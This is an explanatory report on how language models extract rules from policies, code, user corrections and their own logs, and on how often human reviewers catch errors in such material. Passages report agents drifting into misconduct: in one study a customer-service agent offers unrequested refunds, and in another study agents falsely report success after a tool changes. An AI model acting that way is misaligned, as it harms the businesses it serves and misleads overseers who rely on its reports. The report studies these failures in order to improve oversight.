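# When AI-extracted instructions need human review

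## What AI-extracted instructions are and how they go wrong

An AI-extracted instruction is a rule that a language model writes after reading a source, and that a model then follows in later work. The source can be a company's refund policy, the code of a web application, a correction a user typed last week, or the log of a task the model itself attempted. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, does not keep a policy or preference from one conversation to the next unless software adds it to the model's input again. People once wrote all the text that such software adds, but models now write much of it.

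An *extracted rule* is an instruction that a model derived from some *source* and that will steer a model's later behaviour. The open question is when a rule can take effect without a person checking it first. Many teams don't have time to read every rule, but a mistake in an unchecked rule can affect everything the model does afterwards.

### From source to use

Suppose a shop's refund policy contains this sentence: "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval unless the customer holds a premium contract." The shop wants to handle refund requests with an AI agent, a language model that works through a task step by step and can operate other software. Four steps lead from the sentence to the agent's behaviour: source, extraction, admission and use.

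In extraction, a model reads a source sentence and writes something like "If a refund is above $500 and the customer has no premium contract, get a manager's approval." Doing this for a whole document takes a chain of paraphrases. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a system that first finds the passages that give instructions. It splits each passage into units with one condition and one action, then rewrites each unit so that a model can judge whether the condition holds and carry out the action. Next it merges duplicates and flags conflicts. Finally, it checks that every rule still points to a passage and that every passage has a rule. A language model runs the whole process, so the meaning can change at any step.

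*Admission* is the step at which a rule takes effect. Before admission, a rule may go through *human review*, in which a person reads it and approves, edits or rejects it. It may also or instead go through an *automatic check*, which is any test that runs without a person, from a simple format check to the verdict of an *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses another model's output. The *catch rate* of a reviewer or a check is the share of wrong rules that it identifies as wrong, and a *false alarm* is a correct rule that it marks as wrong. People who review machine output miss many errors and are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept that output with less scrutiny than it needs. An organisation that cannot have a person read every rule needs *routing*, a way of deciding which rules go to a person and which enter automatically. It may also keep *provenance*, a record of where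 a rule came from, what produced it and who changed or approved it. One small part of that record is an *authorship label*, which marks a text as the work of a person or of a model.

In the last step, use, the rule reaches a working model, often as plain text in its input. For example, a coding agent starts by loading a *context file*, a text file of instructions with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Other systems turn the rule into code that software enforces regardless of what the model decides. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a service of the second kind that follows much the same steps. A customer uploads a document, the service extracts logical rules and produces a report on how well they match the text, and the customer reviews and tests the result before deploying it.

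### Four kinds of source

A policy document is the easiest source to picture because it already consists of rules. Sun and colleagues ran their system on Wikipedia's roughly 15,000-word policy on neutral writing and obtained more than a hundred rules. Under one of them, an editor who finds a disputed description stated in Wikipedia's own voice should attribute it to whoever holds that view.

Rules have to be inferred from code because code only implies them. Laravel is a framework for building web applications, and its add-on Boost gives coding agents information about a project. Laravel's *Extracting AI rules from an existing codebase* describes how an agent searches an application for conventions its programmers follow, such as storing money as whole cents. The agent needs at least three consistent examples and no serious competing pattern before it proposes a rule. A developer then approves,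 edits or rejects the proposal.

A user's correction is narrower still, since it concerns one case. Nanonets offers agents that read documents such as invoices. When a user fixes a wrong value and adds a note on what should happen next time, the fix becomes a rule for later documents. For example, a user might change a due date and explain that it comes from the payment terms, not the invoice date.

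The fourth source is an agent's own past work. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents*, give the example of an agent that gets a statistics problem wrong and stores a corrective rule about how to calculate a variance. Their system writes such a rule by comparing the failed attempt with a correct one, which it gets from a stronger model, a model with tools or, as a last resort, a human expert. They added this comparison because an agent that reflects only on its failure often blames the wrong cause, since it lacks the knowledge that would have prevented the mistake.

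The model has to supply more of the rule itself as the source moves from policy document to work log. The refund sentence states its condition and exception, but a model that writes a rule from a log of fifty refunds, where neither is stated, has to guess which details mattered and how widely the pattern applies.

### Why a wrong rule differs from a wrong answer

A wrong rule applies to every case that matches it, whereas a wrong answer causes harm once, usually in front of the person who asked the question. The people affected by a wrong rule may never learn that it exists.

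*Hippo* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their own attempts at tasks on websites, describes one case in which a reasonable-looking lesson led an agent to wrong answers. A task asked for the code repositories with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, and the expected answer was that there were none. A model that could see this answer wrote a lesson: report "not applicable" if no repository exceeds the threshold. The agent retrieved the lesson on three related tasks and reported "not applicable" each time, although the right answers named repositories. It failed all eight attempts at each task. A later version of the system hid the expected answer from the lesson-writing model and excluded lucky successes from the comparison used to produce the lesson. The new lesson told the agent to open the project list, sort it by stars and verify the counts, and the agent then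 succeeded in all eight attempts at each of the same three tasks. Because both changes were made at once, the case cannot show which of them helped, but it does show that the agent could do the tasks.

*StateWise* (2026) isolated the effect of a bad entry more cleanly by altering one record in an agent's memory while keeping the other records, the task, the starting state and the safety constraints fixed. This change alone impaired the agent's work and induced unsafe actions. Deleting the record reduced the harm but left the agent without information the task required. A wrong rule therefore needs to be corrected, because just deleting it may replace one failure with another.

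Deleting a faulty rule may not get rid of the error. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call error reproduction. A faulty rule guides an agent's actions, the system records those actions, and a model later extracts new lessons from the record. The model can then write the same error into a new rule, even after someone has deleted the first. Their direct evidence for the whole loop is a statistical association between earlier and later flagged rules, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. In a separate comparison, they let agents write guidance for the task at hand, then either kept it for later or discarded it. Discarding it gave better results in all four settings they tested. This fits the worry about lasting errors, though stored guidance that was correct for one task can also hurt when it doesn't suit the next.

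Agents can also inherit errors when they reuse whole past attempts rather than rules drawn from them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared a driving agent that stored its own imperfect routes with one that stored error-free routes. A performance gap appeared immediately.

Users don't see much of this extraction happen. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had explicitly asked for fewer than 5% of them. The system extracted the rest from ordinary conversation. Some memory entries are facts about a person rather than instructions, but both kinds can shape later replies. Users have little reason to look for entries they never asked for.

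### Two opposite defaults

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps two kinds of memory between sessions. CLAUDE.md files hold instructions that the user writes, such as build commands and naming conventions. Auto memory holds notes that Claude writes for itself while it works, including the user's corrections and approaches the user has confirmed. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files and the first part of an auto memory index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Claude opens the more detailed notes when it needs them.

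Auto memory is on by default for sessions on the user's own machine. The user sees a short message when Claude saves a note, and can read, edit or delete notes at any time. Notes take effect without anyone's approval, so any human review happens afterward.

The two kinds of memory overlap. One command has Claude read the codebase and draft the CLAUDE.md file, so a file of "user" instructions may consist of extracted rules that a user glanced at and kept. And when a user tells Claude to always use a particular package manager, the instruction goes into auto memory unless the user asks for CLAUDE.md by name. This overlap matters if a text's origin is used as a reason to trust it. Neither kind of memory is binding. Anthropic describes both as context and advises users who must block an action to use a hook, a command that runs regardless of what Claude decides.

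In Nanonets, a rule can come from a corrected value, an instruction in the chat or a user who writes it directly into the product's list of rules. Every rule begins as a draft, even one that a user wrote word for word, and the agent does not apply it to future tasks until someone approves it.

With Claude Code, the user doesn't have to do anything until a note turns out to be wrong, but by then the note may have affected several sessions. The draft system requires the user to read every rule, which helps only if the user notices what is wrong. GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, relies on an automatic check of its stored notes against the code. How much any of these approaches can help depends on the kind of error.

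### One sentence, eight failures

The table shows the main ways an extracted rule goes wrong, using the shop's refund sentence as the example. The first row is a faithful rule, and each row below it contains one failure.

| Failure | Extracted rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | If a refund is above $500 and the customer has no premium contract, get a manager's approval. | The agent follows the policy. |
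| Invented content | If a refund is above $500 and the customer has no premium contract, get a manager's approval and a copy of the receipt. | Customers must produce a receipt that the policy never mentions. |
| Scope too broad | If any payment is above $500 and the customer has no premium contract, get a manager's approval. | Ordinary purchases wait for a manager. |
| Shifted threshold | If a refund is $500 or more and the customer has no premium contract, get a manager's approval. | A refund of exactly $500 now needs approval. |
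| Dropped exception | If a refund is above $500, get a manager's approval. | Premium customers lose a privilege they have paid for. |
| Contradiction with another rule | The faithful rule, beside a second one from the returns manual: "Pay any refund requested within 14 days of purchase at once." | For a $700 refund on day three, the agent may follow either. |
| Out of date | The faithful rule, after the shop has raised its limit to $1,000. | Managers keep approving refunds that no longer need them. |
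| Faithful to an untrue source | The faithful rule, although the policy contains a typing error and the owners had set the limit at $50. | Refunds between $50 and $500 go out with no approval. |
| True but useless | Check the amount of a refund before deciding whether it needs approval. | Nothing changes, because the agent would do this anyway. |

A reader can find the first four failures by comparing the rule with the sentence. The comparison won't reveal the other four, because in those the rule doesn't conflict with the sentence. To find them, the reader needs to know the other rules, the current policy, what the owners intended or how the agent behaves without the rule.

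The first four divide further. Invented content, a scope that is too broad and a shifted threshold are errors of *commission*, because the extracted text adds something to the source or alters it. A dropped exception is an error of *omission*, because the extracted text leaves out something in the source. The division is not always sharp. The rule about "any payment" counts as commission because the model replaced the word "refund"; if it had dropped a limiting word instead, the rule would have been just as broad, but the error would have been one of omission. The distinction is still useful because readers find the two kinds of error differently. They can catch an invented receipt by looking for it in the policy, but only a reader who starts from the policy will notice that the premium contract is missing from the rule.

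Both sorts of error last once they are in place. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distortions and omissions in the memory of agents that handle text and images, and most errors of each kind were still there at the end of the dialogue. Distortions survived more often, and nearly all the wrong answers that followed them quoted the distorted record as evidence. Most of the planted errors were in stored information rather than rules, but a rule in the same memory would have no special protection.

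Real extraction systems produce several of these failures. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, work with rules about who may see or change which data, and they describe how a rule's scope can grow during extraction. For example, a sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier, but the extracted rule gives access to the patient's whole record. The rule is well formed, so a test of its structure would not catch the error. One error they recorded came from an empty sentence, so any rule extracted from it was invented. They also found that a condition can be lost after a correct extraction. The software that enforces their rules cannot check a condition such as "after registration closes", so a straightforward export would grant the permission at all times. They recommend leaving such permissions out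 of the export and having the application check the condition.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which explains the Cedar language for writing access rules, contains an error similar to the shifted threshold. The stated requirement limits refunds to $500 or less, but the code beneath it permits only refunds under $500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS does not say whether a person or a model wrote the code, and people make this mistake too. But AWS also offers a tool that automatically converts plain-English requirements into Cedar, and a one-character error in its output would be as easy to overlook.

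Extracted rules can leave out exceptions. In *EDGEGEN*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) had a model extract rules from an airline's customer-service policy. One rule was that baggage must not exceed the free allowance, but the policy allows extra bags at $50 each. An agent that followed the rule would turn away passengers who were willing to pay. Such omissions seem to be common. *GUIDE (2026)*, which describes a system that turns company documents into rules, reports that most of the rules the system sent to people for review captured the main case but missed conditions at the edges.

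Two rules may each be correct and still contradict each other. Claude Code joins the instruction files it finds into one text, and a project's rule does not override a user's. Anthropic warns that if two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Sun and colleagues' system searches for conflicts only among rules that share a topic tag, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons but misses conflicts between rules with no tag in common.

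A rule that was correct when it was admitted can go out of date. Nanonets lists changed approval limits as one cause. Laravel notes that a rule can remain after the code that justified it is gone, so an agent follows a clear instruction about an application that no longer exists. Boost has no automatic way to find such rules. Past success can also make agents less likely to notice a change. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents that had used a tool successfully stopped checking its results. When the tool then changed without notice, their old method failed, but they reported success. With incomplete documentation, they did worse than agents with no experience. The tests used small, artificial tools and changed only one detail of each, but real rules can also change in a single detail, such as a refund limit.

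An untrue source is the hardest failure to find by reading, because comparing the rule with its source more carefully only confirms the rule. The problem is worst when the source is an agent's own past work. Wang and colleagues point out that a record of what an agent did preserves the events but doesn't establish that the actions or explanations were correct. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give an example close to the shop's. A customer-service agent finds in its memory that refunds go together with good feedback, and starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. The records are accurate about what pleased customers but misleading as a guide to what the company wants. In a medical version of the test, an agent whose remembered successes involved calming patients down told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote the remembered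 histories for these tests themselves, so the cases show that agents can draw such lessons, but not how often they would draw them from ordinary work.

Useless rules also do harm, though it is less obvious. Laravel creates certain database files, called migrations, as classes without names, and an established application can contain hundreds of them. An early version of Boost's convention finder used fixed detectors that measured how consistently a pattern appeared. Laravel dropped that approach partly because frequency is a poor guide to value. A rule about nameless migration classes would be correct and well supported by evidence, but almost no help to an agent that would write them that way anyway. Such rules still take up room, and Anthropic recommends keeping a CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably. A few dozen true but useless rules can therefore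 make an agent less likely to follow the one about the manager's approval.

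## How often human reviewers catch errors

Human review stops a wrong rule only if the reviewer notices the error. Most measurements of how often people notice errors come from medicine, where language models now draft messages, notes and summaries for clinicians to approve. Researchers can plant errors in these drafts and count how many the reviewers miss. But the drafts are not rules that steer a model, so the results may not fully apply to, for example, a shop's employees reviewing rules extracted from its refund policy.

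### Physicians who approved drafted replies

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) tested a task similar to an everyday approval step. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area were shown 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

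PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two thirds of the four errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct each error, and only one physician corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45%) sent each faulty draft exactly as the AI wrote it. At least 13 missed each error, so several others must have edited the draft without correcting the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer found the problem, and a company that counts edited rules to show that its reviewers are paying attention may be counting stylistic changes.

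The planted errors resemble the errors in extracted rules. The misspelled drug name is a small alteration, like writing "$500 or more" instead of "above $500". The vaccination advice was outdated. The stomach bug advice would suit many sick children but leaves out the dangerous exception, just as a refund rule that leaves out the premium contract suits most customers. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the stomach bug error.

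The study was small, with twenty participants and four errors. Physicians may read less carefully when no real patient is waiting, or more carefully when they know that researchers are watching. More than a fifth of the drafts were bad, and few companies would keep an extraction system that was wrong so often. With a better system, a reviewer might read a hundred good rules before reaching a bad one. Reviewers could then miss a larger share of the errors, because Biro and colleagues suspect that the many good drafts had already made the physicians less attentive.

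In the survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians still said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. So a company can't rely on its reviewers' own opinions to find out whether they catch errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is an obvious possible explanation for missed errors, because people who have seen a system get things right start to treat its output as evidence. Biro and colleagues also suggest that the draft may have confirmed what the physician already believed, that a plausible diagnosis may have kept the physician from thinking of another, or that an overworked physician may have had little attention to give.

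Their experiment shows how badly an approval step can go, but it can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of the diagnosis, because every physician worked from AI drafts. Suppose that physicians who write their own replies overlook the child's ketoacidosis half the time. Three quarters of the physicians with a draft missed it, so the draft would explain 25 percentage points of the misses and the difficulty of the diagnosis would explain the other 50. To isolate automation bias, a researcher has to keep the case the same and change only the AI's contribution, for example by randomly giving physicians a correct draft, a faulty draft or none.

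How to help reviewers catch more errors depends on why they miss them. A warning to be sceptical might help a reviewer who trusts the system too much, but it won't help one who doesn't know the current vaccination advice.

People may also defer to a machine when they judge whether an error it reports is real. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into written notes. Language models proposed possible errors, and a panel of models, told to refute them wherever it defensibly could, confirmed about one in ten. A physician on the research team then reviewed 21 errors that the panel had confirmed and nine that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. The physician judged 20 of the 21 confirmed errors and all nine rejected ones to be real. A clinician from outside the team reviewed another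 16 items, including four that the panel had rejected, and judged all of them to be real.

Fox and colleagues attribute this to the strictness of the panel, which had rejected real faults because they followed documentation conventions or seemed immaterial. They may well be right, but the two clinicians said yes to 45 of 46 items, so someone who said yes without reading would have scored almost the same. The exercise is some evidence that the confirmed errors are real, but it doesn't show that clinicians can tell a machine's valid objections from its invalid ones.

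### Reviewers with the source beside them

A reviewer of extracted rules can usually check them against the source. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested three clinicians who could also check the source. Each clinician received hospital records and transcripts of medical consultations, along with a language model's summary of each document. The clinicians had to highlight every important sentence that the summary had left out, then edit the summary. In the 38 reviews done without automatic help, they found 50.4% of the omissions.

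The three clinicians behind that average had very different catch rates. One found 70% of the omissions, another 63% and the third 20%. If a company has one person approve its rules, its catch rate will be that person's, which may be far from the average.

The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, but only 15.2% of these were on the researchers' list of omissions. OpenAI's GPT-5 had made the list, using a human-written summary for each text as a guide. When two clinicians labelled a sample of the texts, GPT-5's list matched theirs almost as closely as their lists matched each other.

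The human summaries are a less reliable guide. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 45 human-written notes from one of the two collections that Bedi and colleagues used. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the average was 7.1. If an important fact was missing from the human summary, it may also have been missing from GPT-5's list, in which case a clinician who highlighted it got no credit. Some of the apparent false alarms were therefore probably correct.

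In other respects, the study's conditions favoured its reviewers. The three clinicians were co-authors and had instructions to look for omissions, which a physician clearing an inbox does not. Fox and colleagues call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound. Highlighting a gap also does not repair it, and no clinician scored the edited summaries to check whether the missing facts had been added. The clinicians' own catch rate was no lower in the reviews that came with automatic highlights, so the highlights did not stop them from searching.

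This kind of review is slow. The clinicians took 11.4 minutes per summary, or 8.4 seconds per source sentence. At that pace, checking an extraction from Wikipedia's 15,000-word policy on neutral writing would take an hour and three quarters, assuming an average of 20 words per sentence. The reviewer might still find only half of what the extraction had left out.

### Readers who know they are looking for errors

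People do better when their only job is to find mistakes. Health Tech World's *GPT-4 matches radiologists in detecting errors in radiology reports* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 radiology reports and asked six radiologists to find them. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that attending radiologists (fully trained) and residents (still in training) found 80.0%.

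Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, got lower and more scattered results from 12 radiologists. They gave each radiologist 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of them with planted errors, 64 in all. The best reader found 94% of the errors and the worst 36%. Taken together, the 12 found 65%, and they raised false alarms on only 2 to 8% of the reports. Their catch rate for omissions ran from 42 to 92%, with a mean of 61.8%. (The article's text puts one resident at 25%, where its detailed results have 42%.)

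Omissions are much easier to see in these reports than in extracted rules. Typically, a missing "no" turns "no fracture" into "fracture", or an abnormality appears in the findings but not in the conclusion. A careful reader can notice these errors from the report alone because two parts of it disagree, but the refund rule that lost its premium exception contains no such inconsistency.

The reports were also written by people, so automation bias could not affect the reviewers. Errors were much more common than in ordinary practice. Shen and colleagues ran their best model over 800 ordinary reports, and senior radiologists who checked its flags confirmed 117 errors. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but a second test suggests the difference is not large. It used 50 reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals and 50 that had passed. An attending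 radiologist found 71.7% of the 60 errors and a resident 61.7%, which is close to the attendings' average on planted errors and better than the residents'.

Senior radiologists found 81% of the planted errors, attendings 68% and residents 45%. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* found no such gap between junior radiologists, who caught 80% of errors, and senior ones, who caught 78%. But readers who were not radiologists caught 66%, and readers who were not physicians caught 38%. Knowledge of the field therefore matters when choosing a reviewer. A programmer who approves rules for a refund agent can tell whether a rule is clear, but may not know that premium customers exist.

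Reviewers also raised few false alarms in *RadMatch* (2026), where four radiologists read reports with up to seven planted errors each, without knowing how many to expect. Sixteen of the reports had none, and in 32 readings of these the radiologists logged only three errors, all minor. On reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged 4.2 per reading, so they missed some, but their counts rose steadily with the number planted. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations (findings with no basis) as insignificant. An invented requirement in an extracted instruction, such as a receipt for refunds, would rarely be so harmless.

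### Are omissions harder for people to find?

In these studies, reviewers caught omissions about as often as additions, even though a dropped exception leaves no trace in the rule. In the study by Biro and colleagues, as Fox and colleagues read it, physicians caught a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors. The 12 radiologists found 61.8% of omissions and 62.5% of wrongly inserted words. The clinicians in *CARE*, working without help, found 50.4% of omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the unsupported sentences.

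Each comparison has a weakness. Each radiologist had only 12 omissions and eight insertions to find. One of the three clinicians rewrote most summaries from scratch, and so may have removed some unsupported sentences without noticing that they were unsupported. Still, three different tasks suggest that human reviewers catch omissions about as often as insertions, whereas LLM judges do far worse on omissions.

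Expertise may be the reason. A physician who reads about a painful, swollen leg expects a warning about blood clots and notices when the reply has none. A reviewer who helped write the refund policy also knows what to expect, but one who is new to the policy could find a dropped exception much harder to catch than these figures suggest.

### Catch rate, accuracy and agreement

Researchers report the quality of human review using several measures that look similar but mean different things. If a shop has 100 extracted rules and ten are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all without reading makes the right decision on 90, for an *accuracy* of 90%. If a second reviewer does the same, the two are in perfect *agreement*, but each catches none of the ten errors, so both have a *catch rate* of zero.

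A reviewer's accuracy depends on three quantities: the share of items that are wrong (p), the share of wrong items the reviewer catches (c) and the share of correct items the reviewer wrongly flags (f).

accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

When few items are wrong, the catch rate hardly affects accuracy. Even when many are wrong, reviewers who make very different mistakes can have the same accuracy. In MEDEC, a collection of clinical notes for testing error detection, two physicians decided whether each note contained an error. Fox and colleagues give the physicians' accuracy as 0.81 and 0.69. If half the notes had errors, a physician could reach 0.81 by missing 38% of the faulty notes and raising no false alarms, or by catching every faulty note but wrongly flagging 38% of the good ones, which would waste a lot of other people's time. MEDEC also doesn't test whether reviewers catch omissions,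 because all its errors replace correct content with incorrect content.

The number of errors a reviewer reports gives a catch rate only if someone knows how many errors there were. Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the company whose product they tested, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. According to Fox and colleagues, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If every note the automated reviewer flagged had an error, the clinicians caught at most about a quarter of the faulty notes. If the clinicians found every faulty note, at least about three quarters of the automated reviewer's flags were false alarms.

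The difference could also come from the standard that each reviewer applied. In their own audit, Fox and colleagues replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one while keeping the reviewing model and the evidence the same. The share of candidate errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. That change is larger than the fourfold gap between clinicians and software, so the 6.2% and 24.4% are not proof that people miss three errors in four.

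Agreement measures whether reviewers reach the same verdicts, right or wrong. Researchers usually correct it for chance, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In another study by Bergman and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24. Such low agreement casts doubt on catch rates as well as on the clinicians, because a catch rate depends on which expert decided what counted as an error.

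Low agreement between reviewers can be useful, though. Two of the attending radiologists tested by Shen and colleagues found 69% and 66% of the errors, but their agreement was only 0.02, so they seem to have missed largely different errors. If their misses were independent, together they would have found about 89%. Under the same assumption, two of Biro's physicians, who each missed two thirds of the errors, would still miss 44% as a pair. But misses are rarely independent. Some errors, like the child's ketoacidosis, are hard for everyone, and a second reader with the same training will often miss them too.

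Some studies can't measure human error because they treat human work as the standard. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* scored AI tools against data that two people had extracted independently for published reviews. If both people missed a number that a tool found, the comparison could count against the tool until someone went back to the paper. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* is even less informative about how often reviewers catch errors, because it reports how often eight experts favored an AI system's results over those of GPT-4 plus human post-processing.

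The one third from the patient messages, the 50.4% from the summaries and the 0.81 from MEDEC should not be averaged. The first is calculated over faulty drafts, the second over omitted sentences and the third over whole notes, so the average would not describe how any reviewer performed on any task.

### Checking data extracted for systematic reviews

The work most similar to rule extraction is data extraction for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question. Reviewers read each paper and copy agreed items, such as the number of patients, the dose and the outcome, into a form. A language model can now fill in the form, leaving a person to check the entries against the paper. Extracted rules are likewise structured entries that a person checks against a source before anyone relies on them.

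Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested human review of AI-extracted data in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*. The study took place within six systematic reviews that were already under way, according to the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. One group of reviewers extracted data in the traditional way. In a parallel group, a version of Claude extracted the data first and a human reviewer verified it. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced each entry judged the results. Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded, and they acknowledge that classifying the errors took subjective judgement.

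A trial like this has a big advantage over one that uses planted errors, because a model really made the mistakes and the people checking them have a real review to finish. It also tests whether the checked result is as good as one that people produce alone, which is what an organisation most wants to know. If it is, that would support human checking, even if the verifiers were far from perfect.

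The error rate after verification would not reveal the verifier's catch rate. To measure that, someone has to count the errors before and after the check. If 10% of the model's entries were wrong and 4% were still wrong after verification, the verifier caught 60% of the errors, assuming the verifier added no new ones. If only the 4% is known, it could be due to a good verifier or a good model. Claude models of that generation reached more than 90% accuracy on this kind of extraction, so a verifier has to find a few errors among many correct entries, and attention tends to slip during that kind of task.

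How often reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of error. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested several language models on data extraction for meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of study results. The data they extracted was mostly correct, but all of the models left out key information. Prompts written for the task raised the share of relevant data found by up to 15%. A reviewer who checks only the extracted entries will miss these omissions, which were the main problem.

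The form offers some protection here because it has a fixed space for the dose, which stays empty if the model finds no dose. A policy has no such form. Nobody knows in advance how many rules it should yield or how many exceptions each rule should have, so a missing rule or exception leaves no empty space.

### How far these tasks are from reviewing a rule

None of these studies had people review instructions that would steer a model. *GUIDE* describes faults in the rules its system sent to people, but calculating a catch rate also requires counting the faults those people let through. The medical tasks are easier than rule review in some ways and harder in others.

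| Task | Easier than reviewing a rule | Harder than reviewing a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approving replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | Physicians have trained for years to recognise the conditions in the messages. | The reviewer has no policy to compare the reply with. |
| Finding omissions in summaries (Bedi and colleagues) | The reviewer knows that omissions are the target. | A summary should leave most of the source out, so every gap calls for a judgement about importance. |
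| Proofreading radiology reports (Shen and colleagues) | Many errors make one part of the report contradict another, and half the reports contain an error. | Some errors are tiny, such as a wrong unit or a misspelled character. |
| Verifying extracted study data (Gartlehner and colleagues) | A form lists every item that should be there. | The answer may sit anywhere in a long technical paper. |

Rule reviewers have to think about cases that haven't happened yet, which none of the four tasks required. A clinician reading a note, for example, checks whether it is true of one patient. The rule "If any payment is above $500" looks harmless unless the reviewer imagines an ordinary customer buying a $600 coat. The reviewer must also guess how a model will apply the wording, and whether it will do so sensibly when two rules conflict.

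Because rules are short, a reviewer can compare the refund rule with its one sentence of policy in a few seconds, if someone has put the right sentence next to it. A catch rate near the radiologists' 80 or 90% seems possible when the source is short and the reviewer knows the policy. If the source is long, the reviewer is new to the subject and nearly all the rules in the queue are correct, the catch rate of one third from the patient messages seems a safer guess.

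A company can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors in its own rules instead of relying on guesses of this kind. It can take rules it knows are faithful, shift a threshold or drop an exception in some of them, and slip the altered rules into the review queue at about the rate at which real errors occur. It then records which ones the reviewers reject and removes them all before they can take effect. Biro and colleagues planted only four errors, which was enough to show that most of their physicians missed most of them.

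## How a rule is put before a reviewer

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on what the review page shows. If the page shows only the rule "If a refund is above $500, get a manager's approval," the reviewer can't tell from it that the policy exempts premium customers.

Four working systems give the reviewer more than that. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for agents' memories, with an optional approval step. GitLab, whose platform stores and reviews code, uses a model each week to condense the company's documentation into instruction files for coding agents. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs experiments on recommendation models and extracts lessons for later experiments. Laravel's add-on Boost infers rules from an application's code.

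### What the reviewer sees

memorywire puts a proposed entry beside the current contents of the memory and marks the differences. If the shop's agent follows a $500 limit and proposes a $1,000 limit, the reviewer sees that the number would change. This helps with duplicates and with contradictions between an old rule and a new one, but less with a rule that replaces nothing. A proposal can name its source and give a reason, but the format requires neither, so the reviewer may have nothing to compare a new refund rule with.

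At GitLab, each batch of new rules arrives as a merge request, a proposed change to shared files that shows the old text and the new. Under the company's guidance, reviewers compare the rules with the version of the documentation the model read, which is recorded in every instruction file. They look for missing rules and exceptions as well as unsupported additions. They use that version because any later edits to the documentation would look like extraction errors. They also check earlier versions, in case the documentation's owners deliberately removed a rule that seems to be missing.

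A reviewer can't check a lesson from experiments against a single passage, so AgentX attaches the tasks the lesson came from, the supporting code and measurements, and the conditions under which the lesson applies. The reviewer can then judge whether results from one recommendation model justify an instruction for others.

Boost shows each proposed rule with only the files that support it. A developer can't tell from these files whether others break the rule, and has to trust that the agent looked for counterexamples.

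Showing a source passage helps only if it is the right passage. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which language models picked out the text that supported an answer, and a model then answered the question again using only that text. With passages chosen by three older models, the answer was the same in 53 to 74% of cases. When a passage fails this test, the reviewer has to read the whole document. Newer models probably choose better, but a model that overlooked the premium exception when it wrote the rule may also leave it out of the passage, and the reviewer would then see no conflict between the two.

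A reviewer who has the right passage still has to find the error. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) criticizes the citations in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM for leading users to a source without showing which statements are most likely to be wrong. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a more detailed display that compared each claim in a model's answer with evidence from the original papers. They trusted the answers less than they did with ordinary citations but edited them in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from making much use of the evidence.

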